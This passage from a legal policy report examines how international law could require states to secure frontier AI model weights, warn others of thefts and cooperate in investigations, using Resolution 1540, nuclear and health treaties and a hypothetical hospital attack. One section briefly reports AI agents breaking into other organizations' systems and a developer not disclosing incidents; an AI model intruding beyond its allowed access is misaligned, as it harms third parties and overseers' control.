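### Reports, vacancies and a missing chair

The committee's mandate was originally for two years and now runs to November 2032. For each state it keeps a matrix, a table that lists the state's laws and enforcement measures beside each obligation in the resolution. The matrices show gaps and help donors decide what assistance to offer, but the committee does not use them to rule on whether a state has complied.

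By March 2026, 185 states had submitted a first report and 157 had named a contact point, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent organization that follows the Council. Eight states had still not reported after almost 22 years.

A government's report shows only what it says it has done, which may be much less than the resolution requires. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, counts six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations with national export control legislation. Some of the other five may control exports under more general laws. Even so, this is slow progress on a binding duty that the Council imposed on every state in 2004. Costa Rica was still drafting its national action plan in April 2026, with help from the UN. Council members acknowledge that poorer states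 lack the capacity to do everything the resolution requires. The next full review is due by December 2027.

The committee has also had trouble doing its own work. In August 2025 the Council heard that it was deadlocked over its work program and its vacant expert posts. The committee has since adopted a program submitted by the United Kingdom for February 2026 to January 2027. In March 2026 it had a new coordinator but still only six experts instead of nine. Security Council Report describes an underlying dispute about how independent the experts should be. Russia wants them under the committee's strict direction, while the United States wants less oversight and has complained that one Council member kept them from attending regional meetings.

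The committee also had no chair in the first half of 2026 because of a dispute unrelated to its work. Council members allocate the chairs of all their committees as one package, and they could not agree whether to include a committee on Iran sanctions, which China and Russia say no longer exists. As of July 1, this was the longest such gap since 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). During the gap, the state holding the Council's presidency each month handled only urgent business. A committee on model weights would be part of the same package, so a similar dispute could leave it without a chair for half a year.

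### Do weights already count as "related materials"?

A footnote to Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. These items must also be covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements, or appear on national control lists.

Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution does not account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. Its drafters did not have such technologies in mind, but weights do not fall outside the text merely because they are intangible. "Technology" can include information, and a model that gave real help with a biological weapon could be used to develop one.

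The harder condition to meet is that weights appear on a national control list. The American export control list had an entry for model weights until November 2026, so until then someone could have argued that every state had to secure them. Other governments would surely have rejected this argument, since it would let the United States expand their duties by editing its own regulations. On the more natural reading, a state must secure what is on its own list, so a state that does not list weights would not have this duty.

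A multilateral list would be more persuasive. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological goods, already lists some software and technology. If it added the weights of models that give substantial help with biological weapons, State D could argue that Resolution 1540 already covered them, so the Council would not need to vote again. States outside the group would object that they had no say in the list.

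The resolution would not help with the hospital attack, because it concerns nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and a model that disables hospital computers is none of these. State D could rely on the current text only if the stolen model was also dangerous in one of those fields and a relevant list covered it.

### A parallel resolution in outline

To cover hacking as well, the Council would need a new text. The table shows how each part of Resolution 1540 might translate.

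| Resolution 1540 | A resolution on model weights |
|---|---|
| No support for non-state actors seeking the weapons | No state may help a group steal covered weights or run a stolen copy |
| Laws against non-state actors obtaining the weapons | Stealing, selling or knowingly running stolen weights is a crime in every state |
| Measures to account for and secure materials | Developers and data centers register every copy and meet a security level that rises with the model's capability |
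| Physical protection | Guards, staff vetting and official inspections at every site that holds covered weights |
| Border and export controls | Licenses for transfers abroad, including over a network, and checks on the recipient |
| Committee and national reports | The same, with a technical panel to define covered models |
| No change to rights under existing treaties | No ban on a developer's lawful decision to publish its own model |

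Border controls are the hardest measure to adapt to model weights. Customs officers can find a centrifuge part in a crate, but weights can leave the country through a cable. Checks would be more useful at the data center's own connection, so the operator would have to do most of the work. The UN already expects something similar of shipping companies. According to UNODA, DHL told UN officials in March 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists.

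The last row is a political choice. Without it, many governments would read the resolution as a ban on open-weight models and so oppose it. But if the row is included, a company could still legally publish a model that the resolution had required it to guard. The Council could leave that problem to the no-harm rule or to a later text.

### Which models would it cover?

Resolution 1540 could rely on existing treaties and lists to define dangerous materials. No equivalent treaties or lists exist for AI models, so a resolution on weights would need its own definition.

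The simplest threshold is the amount of computation used in training, as in the European and American laws. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use such thresholds in a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization. They would prefer to regulate by capability, but nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

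A fixed compute threshold would become outdated as training becomes more efficient. By one estimate, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 4 × 10²⁴, far below the original threshold. The threshold would therefore miss dangerous new models, and it would still cover old ones after equally good models were free to download.

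A resolution on weights can avoid some of this because the model already exists when it has to be guarded, so officials can test it. The resolution could use the computation threshold to determine which models a government must test, and the test results to determine how well the company must protect each one.

Someone would still have to update the threshold and the tests. If the Security Council did it, each change would need nine votes and no veto. Copying the 1540 committee would be no better, because its experts' proposals go ahead only if no member objects, so one government could keep a model off the list. The MIRI draft gives its technical body more freedom. That body's director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. A Security Council resolution could copy this arrangement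 if the Council's members were willing to let a technical official bind them for a month.

Leaving the definition to national lists would be easier to negotiate, but it would let State A exempt its own leading company, which is the one State D is worried about.

### The state as thief

Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity not acting under the lawful authority of any state. An officer of State C's intelligence service who steals weights is acting under its authority, so a resolution on weights that copied paragraphs 1 and 2 would not forbid the theft. The Council could add a sentence forbidding states to steal weights from each other's companies, but the intelligence services of several permanent members may want to steal them.

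The gap is smaller than it looks because paragraph 3 requires controls to prevent the weapons' proliferation in general, not only to non-state actors, and because measures such as locked doors and registers of copies work against any thief. A parallel text for weights would therefore require States A and B to protect them from State C too, although A and B could argue that the text's main purpose was to stop criminals and that SL3 was enough.

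Paragraph 1 could also cover some of State C's deniable arrangements. Under the law of attribution, State D has to show that State C instructed, directed or controlled the break-in. Under paragraph 1, it only has to show that State C gave "any form of support" to a non-state actor. Supplying hacking tools to a criminal gang that State C knew was after the weights would probably be enough. State C could avoid the rule by declaring that the gang acted under its lawful authority, but it would then have admitted responsibility for the theft.

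### Would the permanent members agree?

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution. The United States and China matter most, because their companies would bear most of the cost of securing weights.

The United States would gain something from a binding resolution, because American developers keep weights in foreign data centers and the resolution would oblige the host states to guard them. But the Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements with American developers, and it would have to accept a Council-imposed duty that Congress has not enacted. It might also worry that State D would cite the resolution in a claim against the United States.

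China could see the resolution as a way to make every state protect American trade secrets. Its leading developers publish many of their models, so they have less to guard. But China also has criminals and data centers, and a gang with a stolen American model could attack Chinese hospitals as easily as any other country's.

Both governments would most easily accept a resolution aimed only at non-state actors. In 2004 the permanent members could support Resolution 1540 without limiting their own nuclear arsenals. A resolution on weights could similarly leave them free to build frontier models and to spy on each other. Covering only non-state actors would probably get the resolution past a veto, but would also make it weak against State C.

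The Security Council has barely begun to address AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* discusses a statement by four countries that allows for AI issues to be raised in the Council "without staking any governance claims". The General Assembly has done more. In August 2025 it established a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and that year it also created a permanent body on cybersecurity. These can produce evidence and shared language, but none can order a state to inspect a data center.

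### Fifteen states legislating for the rest

Critics of Resolution 1540 objected that the Council was acting as a world legislature. The Council normally responds to a particular war or government, but this resolution imposed general duties, with no end date, on states that had never agreed to them. Some of the countries with the most dangerous weapons also had a veto over the text. The drafting process made this worse. Reaching Critical Will notes that the permanent members discussed the American draft among themselves for months before the ten elected members or the public could debate it.

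The Charter lets the Council decide what threatens international peace and which measures to take, and it does not confine either power to a single crisis. The resolution's preamble declares that the spread of these weapons is such a threat. The Council had already imposed a general duty in 2001, when it required all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism. Nearly every state has reported on its compliance with the resolution, and in March 2026 all the Council's members stressed its continuing relevance. Governments that thought the resolution unlawful would have had little reason to do either.

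This answer is persuasive for nuclear weapons but weaker for AI. Few governments doubt that a terrorist with a nuclear bomb threatens international peace. If the Council required states to secure weights, it would extend its power to a commercial product that millions of people use for ordinary work. It would also be acting before any publicly known attack with a stolen frontier model. The Council's best reply is that it didn't wait for a nuclear terrorist attack in 2004 either, and that a stolen file cannot be recalled.

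The Council could partly address the complaint by debating the draft openly from the start, consulting the states that host data centers, and making the duties expire after, say, five years unless renewed. An expiry date would also stop a single permanent member from keeping an outdated rule in force indefinitely by vetoing its repeal.

### A treaty modelled on nuclear security

States that distrust the Council could negotiate a treaty. The closest precedent is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. A 2005 amendment added Article 2A, which requires each party to run a protection regime for the nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction, including private ones. The regime's aims include preventing theft from sites and vehicles, finding and recovering stolen material, and preventing sabotage.

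Each party must have a legal framework and an authority to apply it, and must follow the article's principles as far as is reasonable and practicable. Under these principles, the license holder has the main responsibility for protecting its material, while the state issues licenses, carries out inspections and enforces the rules. Protection must reflect the state's current assessment of the threat and be stronger for more attractive or dangerous material.

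The nuclear material provision would be a good first draft of a treaty on weights if "weights" replaced "nuclear material". It gives a private operator the main responsibility for security but keeps the government responsible too, and its graded approach resembles a scale of security levels. It does not set a numerical standard, so a treaty on weights would probably need a technical annex.

Recovery is the part that would not work for weights, because other copies may remain. Article 5 of the Convention deals with telling other states about a theft. The Convention also excludes material that states use or keep for military purposes. A weights treaty with the same exception would not cover a model held by an army, and might not cover the copy held by State C's intelligence service.

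Treaties can be slow. The amendment did not enter into force until May 2016, almost eleven years after the parties adopted it, even though the Council had called for all states to join it in Resolution 1887 in 2009. Resolution 1540, by contrast, bound every state on the day the Council passed it.

### What the MIRI agreement says about weights

The MIRI draft of November 2025 is a much more ambitious treaty, meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task. Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" such development within its borders and jurisdiction. Read literally, that is an obligation of result, which goes further than due diligence. Parties would also ban training above 10²⁴ operations and put any cluster of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared, monitored facility.

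The agreement contains much less about guarding weights. Articles I to VIII, which cover training, chips and research, do not expressly require a party to make developers secure the models they already have. Their express security duties concern the inspection system. On request, a party must give the agreement's technical body copies of a model from monitored training runs, including the finished model, and the body must "maintain robust security practices". Inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of a training facility. These rules matter because a body that collected models from many countries would be an attractive target, but they would not have protected the company's copy in State B.

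The omission makes some sense, because a treaty that stops anyone from training more dangerous models leaves fewer dangerous weights to steal. But Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ threshold by mid-2025. Those with unpublished weights would still need guarding. For models whose weights are already public, Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty can't stop people from using them, and propose to limit further training instead.

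The chip rules would help indirectly by making stolen weights harder to use. An undeclared cluster could have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold a two-terabyte model. A thief would have to compress the model, run it very slowly, or use a monitored facility. Monitoring would be a limited obstacle, because the draft's inspectors look mainly for prohibited training, and its notes acknowledge that verifying what an existing model is being used for is much harder.

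Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages. A narrower treaty on securing weights might be one of the easier stages, since it would not require any government to stop its companies from developing AI.

Any treaty would also have to deal with states that leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. That may suit a limit on training, but it would be dangerous for stored weights, because State B could join, attract data centers, and then withdraw while the weights were still there. Resolution 1887 addresses a similar problem in nuclear trade by urging exporting states to make the buyer agree that safeguards on material already delivered will continue even if the buyer ends its inspection agreement.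 State A could likewise let the company send weights to State B only if State B agreed to keep protecting that copy, even after leaving the treaty, until the company had moved or deleted it.

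## When would a state have to tell others about a theft?

Once thieves have the weights, State B can do little to protect that copy, but it may still be able to protect potential victims by warning other states. With a few days' notice, State D's hospitals could back up patient records, fix known software flaws and cut unnecessary connections to the internet. No treaty requires a government to report stolen weights, so State D would have to rely on general rules about danger, which do not specify whom a state must warn or how quickly. Treaties on nuclear accidents, nuclear theft and disease are more precise, and a rule for weights could borrow from them.

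### What general law requires

*Corfu Channel* involved two kinds of warning: a general notice to shipping about the mines and a direct warning to the approaching ships. State B would owe State D something like the direct warning if it learned that a gang was using servers on its territory to prepare an attack on State D's hospitals. If State B knows only that someone has copied the weights, the general notice is the closer comparison, because nobody can yet tell which country is in danger. State B could still object that the copy, unlike the mines, may have left its territory.

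The International Law Commission's Prevention Articles (2001) set out a duty to notify other states before a hazardous activity begins and another in emergencies. Under Article 8, a state that finds a risk of significant harm abroad must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind its assessment. It must then wait up to six months for their response before authorizing the activity. Under Article 17, a state must notify the states likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and give them all relevant information available.

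Article 8 is hard to apply to model weights. A thief could use a stolen model against almost any country, so State A would have to notify nearly every government, and the technical details might help the next thief. Article 8's six-month period is also longer than the lag between the best models and open ones, which is roughly four months. State A could more realistically publish a short account of what the model can do and how officials check its security.

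Article 17 fits a theft better, but State B could argue that State D was no more likely to be attacked than any other country. That argument is weak, because it would require a state to warn of a danger to one neighbor but not of a danger to everyone. The general notice in *Corfu Channel* suggests that State B should warn everyone.

Both articles are only persuasive evidence of custom, and both cover only harm caused through "physical consequences". The duty to notify has firmer authority in environmental law. In a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the ICJ held that a state must notify and consult its neighbor if an impact assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm and consultation is needed to decide how to prevent it.

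It is also unclear whether failing to warn other states is a wrong in itself. Pemmaraju recounts that Quentin-Baxter's outline would have given other states no right of action merely because a state had failed to take a step such as sending information. Quentin-Baxter's successor, Julio Barbosa, dropped that sentence but would have allowed redress only if the failure led to harm. In *Pulp Mills*, by contrast, Uruguay was found to have breached its procedural duties without any proof of pollution, though it had promised by treaty to cooperate. State D's complaint would therefore be much stronger after the attack, especially if it could show what its hospitals would have done with a warning.

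### Three treaty models

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) receives notices under both nuclear treaties, and the World Health Organization (WHO) receives those about disease.

| | Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, Article 5 | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | Theft or other unlawful taking of nuclear material, or a credible threat of it | An event that may become an international public health emergency |
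| Deadline | "Forthwith" | "As soon as possible" | Within 24 hours of the government's assessment |
| Recipient | States that are or may be physically affected, and the IAEA | States that appear to be concerned, and the IAEA where appropriate | WHO |
| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the release, the weather and protective measures | The theft or threat, then information that helps to protect or recover the material | The event and the response to it, then test results, cases, deaths and conditions affecting its spread |

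States wrote the accident convention because of Chernobyl. The reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant on the morning of April 28, and Soviet television announced the accident that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. Five months later, states adopted the convention, which would have required the Soviet government to give an immediate warning.

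Sweden could find out for itself because fallout sets off radiation alarms, but State D has no instrument that can detect a copied file in another country. A government therefore has a much better chance of keeping a theft of weights secret, and State D would need a duty to warn even more than Sweden did.

A duty to notify "forthwith" works only if the state admits that something happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Investigators placed the likely source near the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident and no state sent a notice. The levels in most of Europe were harmless, so a government could also have argued that the release fell below the convention's threshold. State B could likewise deny that the weights were stolen, or claim that the model was too weak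 to require notice.

Article 5 of the physical protection convention is the closest match, because it covers theft and applies even if nobody has been hurt. It also covers credible threats, so State B would have to warn other states if it uncovered a serious plan to steal the weights. Its weakness is that it leaves states discretion, since a state takes "appropriate steps" to inform the countries it thinks are concerned. Article 6 also lets a state withhold information that national law protects or that would endanger its security.

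Outsiders can't easily judge how well Article 5 works, since governments often exchange such reports in confidence. The IAEA also runs a voluntary database, which has recorded more than 4,000 incidents since 1993 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was lost, stolen or otherwise out of control. Warnings can spread quickly. In December 2013, thieves in Mexico stole a truck carrying a hospital's dangerous cobalt-60 source. Article 5 didn't apply, because cobalt-60 isn't "nuclear material" under the convention, but Mexico informed the IAEA, which published the news two days after the theft. The authorities found the source the same day. For stolen weights, a notice would do more to help possible victims prepare than to help the police recover the file.

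The health regulations have the most exact procedure. A government must assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours, using a decision chart with four questions: is the health impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, is it likely to spread internationally, and is it likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade? If the answer to at least two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Cases of a few diseases, such as smallpox, must always be reported. WHO can also ask a government to confirm unofficial reports, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

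COVID-19 tested that procedure. On December 31, 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources, including a notice on the city health commission's website. It asked China for information on January 1, and Chinese officials gave it details of 44 patients on January 3, after the 24-hour deadline had passed. WHO declared an international emergency on January 30. WHO's right to ask questions worked better than the state's duty to volunteer information, because the 24-hour limit for volunteering it starts only after an assessment, which local officials can delay.

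Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but kept the 24-hour deadline for notification. They can't make local officials report bad news to their national government. For model weights, the decision chart is the most useful part to copy, because states use it to judge what an event might lead to before the death toll is known.

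### What the company has to tell its government

A government can report only what it knows, and it will usually learn about a theft from the company. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of becoming aware of it, even if nobody has been hurt. The limit is two days if the model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days if it is involved in a death.

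A developer that has not signed the Code could more easily argue that it has nothing to report until somebody uses the stolen copy. The AI Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but its definition of a serious incident refers to consequences such as death, disrupted infrastructure and serious damage to property, and does not mention stolen weights.

In California, New York and Illinois, a theft of weights becomes reportable only when it results in death or injury. California then gives the company 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. New York gives it 72 hours. These periods fail as a warning system because they begin only after someone has been hurt or killed, though they would be reasonable for an accident investigation.

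An MIT Technology Review article drew attention to the wider gap in September 2026, after several companies' AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes the article, OpenAI did not disclose two incidents from May, involving a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems, until outside researchers uncovered them. It probably had no legal duty to disclose them. Many incidents below the statutory thresholds could be dangerous precursors, according to the article. A theft of weights has a lower threshold than most incidents, since one injury is enough, but the duty to report still arises only after someone has been hurt.

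State B may first hear of the theft from the data center operator. In the EU, the NIS2 directive on network security requires cloud and data center providers to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The national authorities must, where appropriate, inform other affected member states. Inside the EU, a company's report can therefore lead to a warning between governments, with less dependence on the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that duties that rely on disclosure by the model's provider work badly when several companies share responsibility. They write about AI agents, but a theft can go unreported for the same reason if the operator sees strange traffic and assumes that the developer has dealt with it.

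### An actual delay

A case involving OpenAI shows how long a warning can take, although no weights were stolen. A portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August, and Australia learned of it on September 10.

The access happened by the end of June, at least 72 days before Australia learned of it. OpenAI discovered it at least a month after it happened and at least ten days before Australia knew. A five-day reporting deadline for the company and an immediate one for its government would have shortened only the delay after the discovery. To shorten the earlier delay, the company would have needed to notice the access sooner, so a duty to report has to come with a duty to monitor.

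### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China announced a direct line for AI incidents. The White House called it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to AI incidents (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference probably matters little, since "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

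China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, China's commerce ministry announced on September 24, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the dialogue, and the governments later set November 27 for the next round, the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

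On November 10, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He thought either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on November 17 that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

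Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that week. Bessent's main news afterwards was that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The incident channel, however, does appear in both governments' published texts.

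A theft of weights would seem to count as a serious incident involving a country's model, but neither government has published a definition. The channel would be most useful if criminals stole an American or Chinese model, since both countries would then be in danger and neither would be the suspect. If Washington believed that Chinese intelligence had the copy, a call would be an accusation, and officials might prefer not to reveal what they knew. The channel also doesn't help State D unless State D is one of the two countries. As state practice, the arrangement shows that both governments see the value of early warnings, but because it is between two rivals, it is weak evidence that they think they have a duty to warn other states.

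### The theft in State B, hour by hour

Suppose the criminals finish copying the weights at hour 0. At hour 30, the data center's monitoring system flags unusual traffic and the operator calls the company. At hour 48, the company confirms that someone has taken a complete copy. The attack on State D's hospitals begins at hour 216, nine days after the theft.

The table assumes that governments have adapted each legal model to cover AI model weights, and that each government acts as late as its rule permits. It compares a company that tells State A and State B immediately with one that takes all five days allowed under a rule like the EU Code's.

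| Model | Company reports at hour 48 | Company reports at hour 168 | Does the warning reach State D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law, Article 17 | Soon after hour 48 | Soon after hour 168 | Only if State D seems likely to be affected |
| Nuclear accident | Almost at once | Almost at once, two days before the attack | Yes, if possible victims count as "affected" |
| Nuclear theft | Soon after hour 48 | Soon after hour 168 | Only if State D appears to be concerned |
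| Disease | By hour 120, four days before the attack | By hour 240, a day after the attack begins | Only when the central body passes it on |

On the slow schedule, the health model warns other states too late even though everyone meets every deadline. The company takes 120 hours, and the government takes 48 to assess the theft and another 24 to send the notice. By then, the hospitals are already offline. WHO may also have to withhold a government's notice from other states until, for example, it finds that measures to stop the spread are unlikely to succeed. A similar body for model theft should reach that conclusion immediately, because thieves can copy the file at will.

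The American state laws would not require a report before the attack. If the company learned at hour 216 that patients had died and that the stolen model was responsible, New York's deadline would fall at hour 288 and California's ordinary deadline at hour 576, on the 24th day. California's 24-hour rule could move its deadline up to hour 240 if more patients were in imminent danger. California's law lets officials pass these reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments.

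The first notice could be short. State D needs to know that somebody has copied a model able to carry out long cyberattacks, roughly when it happened, and what its hospitals should do first. State B could explain later how the thieves got in. More than a hundred states have named officials for a UN directory of contacts for cyber incidents, so State B would know whom to call in many countries.

Both State A and State B should send the notice. The accident convention covers the facilities and activities of anyone under a state's jurisdiction or control. By the same logic, the duty to report a theft would fall on both the developer's state and the host state. If each waited for the other, State D might hear from neither, while a duplicate warning would be very little burden.

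In the second variant, where State C's intelligence service is the thief, discovery might come after 20,000 hours rather than 48, because the best intruders can stay hidden for years. A deadline that starts with discovery can't help State D before then.

### Why a government might keep quiet

State B may know about the theft only because it has a spy in the gang or in State C's intelligence service. A detailed warning could get that person killed. That risk is a good reason to leave out how State B knows, but seldom to send no warning, since State D can protect its hospitals without knowing the source. Similarly, Article 14 of the Prevention Articles lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but requires it to cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. If only one person could have known about the theft, though,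 even a vague warning might expose them. State B could then more easily defend a delay, at least while no attack seemed close.

A warning can also attract more criminals. They learn from it that a copy of the model exists and may be for sale, and that the company had a weakness they could try to exploit before the company fixes it. State B could avoid much of this by warning governments and hospitals in confidence and publishing the news later. But a warning shared with more than 190 governments won't stay secret for long, and one of them may be State C. State B might have to choose between telling a few trusted states quickly and telling everyone something less useful.

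Governments also fear being punished for reporting. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of COVID-19 on November 24, 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If State B reports a theft, AI companies may move their models to a country that has reported none, perhaps because it doesn't look for thefts. The physical protection convention requires states to protect the confidentiality of information they receive in confidence. A treaty on weights could also bar other governments from restricting business with a state merely because it sent a warning.

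The last reason is that State D could later use State B's notice against it in a legal claim. State D would learn from the notice that the theft happened on State B's territory, when officials learned of it, and perhaps which defense failed. States could agree in a treaty that a warning is not an admission of fault, much as some domestic laws prevent a patient from using a doctor's apology as evidence of negligence. Such a clause should protect only the notice itself, because otherwise a state could avoid responsibility by mentioning every damaging fact in a warning.

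Even without that protection, State B's lawyers should usually advise it to warn other states. If State B took reasonable care, the theft alone does not put it in breach, and a prompt warning is further evidence of its care. If it was careless, a warning may still prevent the attack that would make it liable. Silence is safer only if the theft is never discovered. Otherwise, State D can argue that State B, like Albania, knew of the danger and did not warn others.

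## What help would a state owe to a cross-border investigation?

The evidence needed to identify the thieves is in several countries. State D's police can examine the hospitals' computers, but the records of how the weights left the data center are in State B, where foreign police can't search without permission. State D would have to ask for mutual legal assistance, the procedure by which one state collects evidence for another's criminal case. Treaties on mutual legal assistance require State B to give substantial help, but they let a government refuse when its own security is at stake.

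### How a request travels

The most widely used rules for computer evidence are in the Budapest Convention of 2001. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) reprints the treaty with its protocols and the drafters' explanations.

Police first have the data preserved, because a formal request may take weeks or months and operators delete many records sooner. State D sends a short message naming the suspected offense, the records it wants and why it needs them. State B then orders the operator to keep the records for at least 60 days. Because the operator doesn't hand anything over yet, State B can't require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, except under a limited reservation for offenses outside the Convention. Each party must staff a contact point around the clock to handle these requests.

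State D's prosecutors use the 60 days to write the formal request. They send it to State B's central authority, usually an office in the justice ministry, which checks whether a treaty covers the request and whether any ground for refusal applies. If the office approves, a prosecutor or the police in State B obtain whatever order domestic law requires, typically a judge's warrant or an order to produce the records. State D's courts might not admit evidence gathered without certain procedures, such as taking a witness's statement under oath, so State B should follow the procedures State D asks for unless its own law rules them out.

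Finally, the central authority sends the records to State D. It may require State D to use them only in the investigation named in the request, which could stop State D from using them in a later claim against State B itself.

State D may be able to avoid some of this. Under Article 32, police may obtain data stored in another party's territory if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. The AI company could therefore volunteer its own access records, but probably not the data center operator's, which belong to another business.

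### Which treaty would carry it

If State B and State D are both parties to the Budapest Convention, they can use it immediately. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, according to the CADE Project's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party, but China and Russia are not.

The Convention's Second Additional Protocol would make requests faster. It lets police send an order for a customer's identity directly to a service provider abroad. Traffic data show where a transmission came from and where it went. A state that receives a request for them should try to serve the order on the provider within 45 days, and must give the provider no more than another 45 days to answer. In an emergency, meaning a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, the contact points can obtain stored data without a formal request. State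 D could use that provision while its hospitals were still offline.

These faster procedures apply to "service providers", which include companies that store data for users of a communication service. A cloud company probably qualifies, but a developer that stores weights in its own building may not. State D might then have to use the slower route for the site it needs to investigate.

The Protocol also needs five ratifications to take effect. Hungary became the third state to ratify it in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *CyberSPEX*, and Costa Rica became the fourth, according to the CADE Project's *Costa Rica ratifies Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*.

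The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach more countries. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and 96 countries had signed it by December 4, 2026, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). But it had only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force. The Dutch government's treaty database lists those three countries as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and includes China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the European Union among the signatories (Overheid.nl, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*). The United States has not signed.

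For now, a request between the United States and China would rely on a bilateral agreement they signed in 2000. Many pairs of states have similar treaties, and the Budapest Convention generally leaves those treaties' procedures in place. If State B and State D have no treaty, State D can still ask through diplomats, but State B can refuse for almost any reason.

### Is copying weights a crime everywhere?

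Many states help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law, a condition called dual criminality. The offense can have a different name in each state. If State D asks for help with a theft it calls economic espionage, the request meets the condition as long as State B punishes the same conduct under its hacking law.

Outside intrusion is the easiest case. Article 2 of the Budapest Convention and Article 7 of the UN Convention both require parties to criminalize intentional access to a computer system "without right", but they allow a state to limit the crime to people who break through security measures. Azerbaijan has done so under the UN Convention. If the company left its weights on a server with no password, a stranger who downloaded them might not be guilty of illegal access in Azerbaijan.

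Insiders are harder to prosecute for hacking, because an engineer whose job includes opening the weights file arguably has a right to access it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a person entitled to obtain information from a computer does not break the main federal hacking law by obtaining it for an improper purpose. Prosecutors would then have to charge another crime, most likely theft of trade secrets.

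Trade-secret theft is a crime in the United States and China, but not everywhere. TRIPS requires World Trade Organization members to protect trade secrets but not to make stealing them a crime, and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets provides only civil remedies. The UN Convention doesn't clearly fill the gap. Its article on theft, as published in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), covers causing someone "a loss of property" by entering, changing, deleting or suppressing data, among other means. An engineer who copies weights leaves the original untouched, so he could argue that the company has suffered no such loss.

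The UN Convention could still help State D obtain evidence, because it also provides for sharing electronic evidence of "serious crime", meaning any offense with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Trade-secret theft carries up to ten years in the United States. But State B could refuse to share evidence if it insists on dual criminality and does not punish trade-secret theft.

China has proposed a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention that would add intellectual-property offenses, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The European Union, the United Kingdom and others want governments to show that existing law is inadequate before they add crimes. Insider theft of weights is a fairly good example of a gap in existing law. But China's proposal would also make it an offense to spread false information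 with AI, so a government that wanted only a trade-secret offense would have good reason to oppose it.

### What the Ding case showed

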